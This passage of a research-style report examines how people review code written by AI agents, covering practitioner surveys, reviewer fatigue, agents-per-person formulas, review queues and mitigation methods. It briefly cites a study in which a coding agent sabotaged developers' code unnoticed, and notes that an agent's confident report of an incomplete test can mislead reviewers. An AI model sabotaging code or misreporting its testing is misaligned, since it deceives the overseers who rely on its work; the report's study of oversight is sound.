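The last column favours common measures because respondents could only choose ones they had encountered. Only 10% named training and knowledge-sharing sessions as a favourite, but only 12% had experienced them, so most of those who had must have chosen them. These are all opinions, and the researchers didn't test whether any of the measures led to better reviews.

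### What it takes to approve an agent's change

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports further answers from what is evidently the same survey of 239 practitioners. The survey included matching questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI. 61.1% of respondents wanted more evidence before approving AI-written changes than before approving human-written ones, 27.6% wanted about the same, and 11.3% wanted less.

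The kind of evidence changed too:

| What respondents said | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| I approve once I can reason through all the critical cases myself | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| I approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| If part of a change remains uncertain, I block it | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| I check difficult logic by running or reading tests | 52.1% | 65.0% |
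| I check difficult logic by rewriting part of it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| I check difficult logic by simulating it in my head | 56.4% | 46.2% |

Reviewers use tests more when AI wrote the change, but fewer of them treat passing tests as a good enough reason to approve it. Both findings make sense if the agent also wrote the tests. A test that shares the agent's misunderstanding is still useful for exploring the code, but a pass proves little. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

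Respondents showed the same doubt about refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what the program does. If the tests passed, 52% would probably accept a person's refactoring without further explanation, but only 20% would accept an AI's. The wording of the two questions differed slightly, which may account for part of the gap.

Respondents also ranked eight review activities by the time they spend on them, from 1 (most) to 8 (least). Running the code locally or trying it out went from an average rank of 5.98 for human-written changes to 4.91 for AI-written ones. This was the largest change for any activity, and it moved running the code from seventh place to fifth. Respondents still spent more time on difficult logic, tests and the surrounding code.

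These answers show a stricter standard for approval, but they don't necessarily show that reviewers spend more hours reading. Reasoning about difficult logic had the same average rank, 3.18, for both kinds of change, and fewer people simulated AI-written code in their heads. The ranks also describe only how people divide their time, so someone who spent twice as long on every activity would rank them the same way.

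Developers may also respond to an "AI-written" label differently from how they say they would. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment with 385 developers in which labelling code as human-written or AI-written had no clear effect on whether they accepted it. In real projects, though, AI-written changes differ in more than their label. Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve, 41% mentioned missing knowledge of the project and 30% the lack of a person who could answer for the code.

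### Thinking about design is not the same as trying the product

Attention to "higher-level concerns" is different from the behaviour review that Jain and others recommend, and a reviewer can do either without the other. The shop's reviewer might ask whether the apps should calculate discounts at all, or whether a discount should cover the delivery charge. These are questions about design and intent, which the reviewer can settle by reading the change and talking to its author. But somebody has to open the checkout on a small phone to discover that the code field covers the "Pay" button.

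The 71% in the study by Newman and colleagues is about design and intent. No question in the paper's tables covers whether reviewers run the product, and none of the 14 general measures that respondents could choose from involves trying it out. The study is good evidence that reviewers think about larger questions than before, but it can't show whether they test more.

The survey by Rahman and colleagues does include running the code, and those answers suggest that reviewers check behaviour. But "running code locally" can mean anything from calling a single function to paying for an order on three devices. The survey also compares AI-written changes with human-written ones, so it doesn't show whether reviewing has changed over time. Reviewers at Microsoft were already trying out some changes in 2013. A few survey respondents asked authors for screenshots, screen recordings or accessibility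 checks, for both AI-written and human-written changes.

The surveys seem to disagree about design. Rahman and colleagues' respondents gave design and maintainability a lower priority for AI-written changes, with the average rank falling from 4.75 to 5.30 (a higher number means a lower priority). Understanding the author's intent from the description fell further, from 2.98 to 4.01.

The difference in the questions may explain much of this. A Microsoft developer may think more about design than three years ago but still spend a smaller share of review time on it when an agent wrote the change, because checking whether the code works comes first. The Microsoft developers also had more help with small faults, since 93% had seen an automated reviewer comment on changes they reviewed. People who spend less time on a change's description may still care about its intent but expect an AI-written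 description to be unreliable.

For many reviewers, their own judgment of the code matters more when an agent wrote it. Over half of Rahman and colleagues' respondents approve an AI-written change only after working through the critical cases themselves, almost twice the share who do so for human-written changes. Monperrus, by contrast, wants people to stop inspecting most code and read the agents' conclusions instead. Practitioners who have reviewed agents' work often don't seem ready to do that, at least in the open-source projects where Rahman's team recruited most heavily.

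### Fatigue and lost understanding

Review has also become more tiring. In the study by Newman and colleagues, 56% felt more mentally drained by it than before, while 24% did not, and 53% had less patience and focus for it, while 19% disagreed. One interviewee, who had been expected to stay in full control of the code, suddenly could no longer bear to read it line by line.

Teaching through code review suffers as well. Reviewing felt less like mentoring to 62% of respondents, while 19% disagreed. One interviewee described giving comments to an author who forwarded them to an agent. Some of Rahman and colleagues' respondents had stopped writing long explanations for people who submitted unmodified AI output, and the average rank of writing feedback fell from 5.25 to 6.06.

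It is less clear whether reviewers understand their codebases less well. When Newman and colleagues asked whether review had become less valuable for keeping up with the codebase, 43% agreed and 38% disagreed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several interviewees still depended on review to understand their code. One was reluctant to hand it over to an agent because it was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product."

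Practitioners who write about the subject are more worried. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, analysed 76 blog posts, articles and discussions about "cognitive debt", which is close to what Agarwal and colleagues call comprehension debt. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) explains that some researchers use the term for an individual's fading skills. For a team, the loss of shared knowledge matters more, because one person can know little about the payment code as long as a colleague knows it well.

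According to these accounts, the debt can build up unnoticed while the product works and its tests pass. Running the shop's checkout would not reveal it. The team discovers the debt when it has to change, explain or urgently repair the code. The writers blame fast code generation, pressure to deliver and shallow reviews.

Tavantzis and colleagues searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so they found people who believed there was a problem. They don't estimate how common the problem is. Their sources suggest keeping changes small enough to review, writing down the reasons for decisions, and requiring somebody to show that they understand a change before it merges. The sources also recommend regular meetings to share knowledge, like the ones Lopopolo's team held every day.

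Nearly everyone in these studies learned to review before agents wrote much of the code. Only 8% of Newman and colleagues' respondents started after that, too few to show whether new reviewers come to know a codebase as well as those who started earlier did.

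## How many agents one reviewer can keep up with

Many reviewers say they can't keep up, but a team can't work out from that how many agents to run. Researchers who study people supervising robots have a formula for a similar problem.

### A formula from robot research

A robot that can work alone for a while leaves its operator free to direct others. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the fan-out. For coding agents, the formula is:

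agents per person = unattended time ÷ attention time + 1

The unattended time is how long an agent can work before it needs a person. The attention time is how long the person then needs to check the result and set the next task. Suppose an agent at the shop works alone for 60 minutes and its developer then needs 15. While that agent works, the developer has time for four others, so the answer is five. The answer changes with either number:

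| Unattended time | Attention time | Agents per person |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 |
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 3 |
| 120 minutes | 15 minutes | 9 |
| 120 minutes | 30 minutes | 5 |
| 120 minutes | 60 minutes | 3 |

Longer runs help only if attention time grows more slowly than unattended time. An agent that works for two hours will usually change more than one that works for an hour, and if its changes take twice as long to check, the developer can't supervise any more agents than before. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take its operator so long that nothing is gained. Writing a very detailed specification for a coding agent can have the same drawback.

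Running more agents doesn't necessarily produce more finished changes. A developer who spends 15 minutes on each change can handle at most 32 in an eight-hour day, whether five or nine agents produce them. Longer agent runs help only if each change accomplishes more.

Olsen and Wood tested the formula experimentally in *Fan-out*. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), people directing simulated robots in a search task gained little from having more than about eight, though Olsen and Wood expected that number to depend heavily on the task.

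The formula also leaves the developer no spare time, since five agents that need 15 minutes each fill the entire 75-minute cycle. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping to that limit would reduce the number of agents from five to three.

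Cummings and Mitchell also measured how long robots wait for help. They had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones, with software that automated the work to different degrees. Including the waiting times in the formula cut the predicted number of drones per person by 36% to 67%. Operators' failure to notice that a drone needed help caused 63% of the waiting in the easier scenario and 72% in the busier one. Only three people used each version of the software, so the percentages are rough.

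Researchers still use the formula. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone pilots, used it to choose fleet sizes and added five seconds to the manual control time for pilots to take in the situation. A developer returning to a half-forgotten change may need several minutes to do the same.

### Trying out every change by hand

Checking behaviour by hand can take longer than reading the code. Suppose the shop has six important user flows and four platforms: the website on a computer, the website on a phone, and the two apps. If each flow takes two minutes, checking them all takes 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 minutes per change, so ten changes fill an eight-hour day. If agents work unattended for an hour, the formula gives 2.25, so the developer can keep up with two agents.

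At the pace Fagan recommended, a person could inspect 120 lines of code in those 48 minutes. For any smaller change, a full test by hand therefore takes longer than reading the code. The number of combinations to test also grows quickly. Repeating every flow with large text, the setting in which some customers would find the "Pay" button covered, doubles the time to 96 minutes.

Agents can go through the flows instead of a person, but 24 two-minute recordings still take 48 minutes to watch at normal speed. The team saves time only if a person skips most of them. In the earlier example, the testing agent sent 24 of every 100 changes to a person. At that rate, ten changes would need about two hours of testing by hand instead of eight, but the team would have to accept some false passes.

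### Waiting for the reviewer

The fan-out formula assumes that an agent waits for the developer to check its work before continuing. Many teams instead let agents start new tasks while earlier changes await review. A queue then forms even when the reviewer has enough time overall, because several changes may arrive together or one may take unusually long to review.

Suppose one person reviews all the changes, each review takes 30 minutes on average, and changes arrive at random. The load is the share of the day that the reviewer spends reviewing:

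| Load | Changes reviewed in eight hours | Average time from submission to verdict, if review times vary widely | The same, if every review takes exactly 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 60 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 70% | 11.2 | 100 minutes | 65 minutes |
| 80% | 12.8 | 150 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 95% | 15.2 | 600 minutes | 315 minutes |

Raising a reviewer's load from 80% to 95% gets only 2.4 more changes reviewed a day. When review times vary widely, it also makes the average change take four times as long to get through review, which at 95% is more than a working day.

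Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply the standard formula for such queues to people who check AI's work:

average wait before review = load ÷ (1 − load) × (1 + v) ÷ 2 × average review time

*v* measures how much review times vary. It is 0 when every review takes the same time and 1 in the table's third column, where most reviews are short and a few are very long.

AI can reduce the average attention a task needs and still lengthen the wait, because the wait also depends on how much tasks vary in length. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes a person about an hour without AI. With AI, the person spends 30 minutes checking a draft, but 15% of tasks come back later with a missed error and need another two hours and 20 minutes on average. The average attention per task falls from 60 minutes to 51. But if a new task arrives every two hours on average, the formula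 gives a wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without, because an occasional long repair delays every task behind it. AI shortens the wait only when the person would otherwise be close to overload. At nine tasks every ten hours, the wait falls from about five hours to three.

The queue also affects how carefully people check. In the earlier rule for when to read a change, *c* is the cost of reading it. When other changes are waiting, that cost includes the delay to all of them, so it makes sense to check fewer. In an example from Bartolucci and Vivo, risky drafts become more common, the queue grows, and the best threshold for checking a draft rises from an 11% chance of an error to 33%. The reviewer would check a draft with a 20% chance of an error in the quieter period but approve it unread in the busier one.

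This offers another explanation for what Yu and colleagues found in public repositories. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about 0.5 fewer comments per review, while those whose approval rate hardly changed commented about as much as before. The first group may have grown careless or been seeing better code, but they may also have been rationing their time sensibly.

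Review limits the speed of the whole process even without a queue. In the earlier example of Amdahl's law, review was 20% of the work, so the team could work at most five times as fast. If agents' changes take twice as long to review, the limit drops to two and a half times.

### Developers with several agents

In practice, developers run about as many agents as these calculations suggest. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft who regularly run agents in parallel for *ParallelPilot*. Eight usually had three sessions open, and most of the others had between two and four. OpenAI's engineers struggled with more than three to five sessions at once. One of the Microsoft interviewees delegated small, isolated problems to 20 agents in the cloud, which is possible when each needs little attention.

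All 14 described the extra work of coordinating and monitoring agents. One had forgotten what they told an agent by the time they returned to it. Others discovered that an agent had been waiting for them to answer a question they hadn't seen, much as the drone operators didn't notice that their drones needed help.

Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans which tasks can run side by side, keeps a record of each session and shows which agents need attention. They tested it with 16 developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, who had 20 minutes to complete six small tasks with the tool and 20 minutes for six others without it:

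| Result | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents in use at once, on average | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |

The developers completed 63% more tasks per minute with the tool, but didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at correcting the agents. They didn't have to review or merge any code, so the experiment measured how many agents they could keep busy, which is probably more than the number whose work they could check.

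Developers can also miss what an agent does wrong. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers, 94% of whom failed to notice that a coding agent had sabotaged their code. Of those who received an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code anyway.

The fan-out formula counts an agent's unattended time as free for the developer. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) reports that people waiting for an agent kept part of their attention on it, because it could finish, get stuck or ask a question at any moment. The participants had only one task, and running several agents would probably divide their attention further.

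Agents could reduce these interruptions by asking fewer questions when the person is busy. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which several agents share one person. The paper recommends a central system that weighs each question against the attention it would take. When the person is in demand, agents search longer for the answer themselves, though the records they find may be out of date.

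Agents also lose track when they switch between tasks, so putting several tasks into one session isn't a good way to save the developer's attention. *Switch-SWE* (2026) tested seven coding agents both when they worked on a task without interruption and when they had to switch between unfinished tasks. Switching lowered the share of tasks they completed by an average of 11.5 percentage points and raised the cost for all seven. Separate sessions avoid this, but the developer then has to switch between them.

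### Harder changes and longer queues

A reviewer who takes enough time can still reach the wrong verdict. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), 385 developers reviewed a change in either simple or complex code and decided whether to accept a suggested revision to it. Some of the revisions were wrong, and developers accepted those more often when the code was complex. This is the same experiment in which "AI-written" labels had no clear effect.

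This test covered single revisions, not a full day's reviewing. But it suggests that if a longer run, such as two hours, produces a more complex change, the reviewer may need more time and also be more likely to approve a mistake.

Much of the data on how long reviews take in companies comes from firms that sell tools for the problem. Osmani cites figures that Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers and published in March 2026. As teams went from low to high use of AI, the median review time rose by 441.5%, to about 5.4 times its earlier level. This could happen without anyone reading more slowly. In the queue with widely varying review times, raising the load from 50% to 91% has the same effect.

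A simple queue doesn't fit all the data, though, because it would increase the average review time as much as the median, and the average only about doubled. Perhaps quick approvals became rarer while the slowest reviews changed less.

Faros also found a rise in unreviewed merges, which Osmani takes as a sign that reviewers couldn't keep pace. He says nobody decided to stop reviewing, but some teams deliberately let low-risk changes through, and the total doesn't distinguish these from changes that reviewers didn't get to. Incidents per pull request more than tripled, which is worrying, but teams that use AI heavily may also have changed in other ways.

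Osmani also cites GitClear, which sells software for measuring developers' work. Daily AI users produced about four times as much code as non-users, but only about 12% more than they had produced a year earlier, on GitClear's measure of productivity. Osmani calls the gap between these figures "the review problem". But the first figure compares different people and the second compares the same people over time, so the gap can't measure how much productivity is lost to review.

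Danjou (2026), in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, gives figures for his own company, Mergify, which sells software for merging code changes. Its engineers each opened an average of 1.3 pull requests per working day in 2023 and 2.7 in 2026. If they shared the reviewing equally and each review took half an hour, each engineer would spend about 80 minutes a day on reviews, which is manageable. But Danjou says that on most teams only one or two senior engineers are trusted to approve changes to certain parts of the code.

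Suppose a team of ten has two such engineers, who share all the approvals and spend 30 minutes on each change. At Mergify's 2023 rate, each spends 41% of their time on reviews, and a change takes about 50 minutes from submission to decision. At the 2026 rate, which is roughly double, each spends 84% of their time on reviews, and a change takes more than three hours, nearly four times as long. Training a third person to approve changes would cut that to about 70 minutes.

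Danjou sometimes runs seven sessions at once. He says he is limited by how much he can review and merge "before context-switching kills me", and that working this way makes his judgment worse.

### Ways to stretch a reviewer's day

Sorting changes by risk saves the most time when many changes are harmless. Sixteen half-hour reviews fill an eight-hour day. If half of those changes need only a five-minute look, the total falls to four hours and 40 minutes. Osmani has an agent sort incoming changes to his own projects into those that look safe, those that need work and those that are dangerous. He quickly confirms the safe ones, spends his time on the rest and merges nothing automatically.

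The risk in sorting changes is that some end up in the wrong group, and people disagree about which changes are safe. Danjou would just spot-check a refactoring that passes its tests. But among the practitioners Rahman and colleagues surveyed, AI lost the most trust on refactoring. 146 were less willing to accept a refactoring from an AI than from a person, and 21 were more willing. Their caution seems justified, since tests may not cover everything a refactoring can break.

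Checking only a sample of changes takes even less time, but it is better for measuring quality than for protecting customers. If a person checks one change in ten, the other nine merge unchecked. Even if 50 randomly chosen changes contain no defects, up to about 6% of all changes could still be defective. Yu and colleagues suggest also taking a second look when one reviewer has approved many agent-written changes in a row.

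Smaller changes are easier to understand, and the agent can start correcting the first while the reviewer reads the second. But the reviewer may need time to learn the background to each one. If that takes ten minutes and the reviewer then reads 20 lines a minute, a 600-line change takes 40 minutes. Splitting it into six 100-line changes raises the total to 90 minutes if the reviewer has to relearn the background each time.

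Splitting also makes testing by hand much slower, because testing the six parts separately would take almost five hours. The shop would do better to read the parts separately and test them together in 48 minutes. If one flow then fails on one platform because of a single part, the tester can find that part in at most three more attempts by removing half of the parts that could be responsible each time. This is harder if the parts depend on each other. Testing the parts together also means that a defect may stay in the main version until the test.

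A team can also limit the number of unfinished changes. In the queue with widely varying review times, an average of four changes are waiting or under review at 80% load, and 19 at 95%. Long waits also lead to conflicts between changes, as OpenAI's desktop team found. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and risk level. When reviewers exceed it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. This leaves some agents idle, which is usually better than having them produce changes nobody has time to check.

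Agents can also prepare the evidence. Osmani advises teams not to review a change until it comes with a statement of its purpose, the test results and proof that the code has been run. The reviewer then doesn't have to work these things out, but the agent spends more time on each change, and a confident report of an incomplete test can mislead the reviewer.

Being able to undo a change quickly makes a light review less risky. If the shop withdraws a broken payment step after ten minutes instead of a day, it avoids more than 99% of the lost sales. But undoing a change doesn't repair all damage. If the missing permission check lets customers create their own discount codes, restoring the old version won't bring back the goods they have already received. Somebody or something also has to notice the fault, so quick rollback suits obvious failures, such as a sudden drop in orders.

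Checking the specification first catches mistakes while they are easy to correct. If the developer decides how to round half a cent before the agent starts, the agent doesn't have to rewrite the calculation later. Kun Chen, the solo developer who ships about 40 pull requests a day, works this way with 20 to 30 agents. In an eight-hour day, that leaves Chen 12 minutes per pull request, including the planning. By the fan-out formula, 25 agents would each have to work unattended for 4.8 hours. This fits Chen's account of agents that follow a detailed plan for hours, but 12 minutes leaves hardly any time to check each result in person. Checking the plan also doesn't show whether the agent followed it.

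Whichever of these methods a team uses, it needs to know whether its reviewers still find defects. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends inserting known errors into the changes awaiting approval and counting how many the reviewers catch. Suppose one change in five is defective, and a reviewer who handles ten changes a day catches 80% of the defects. At 20 changes a day, the same reviewer catches 40%. The reviewer now approves far more changes but still stops an average of 1.6 defects a day, while the number that get through rises from 0.4 to 2.4.
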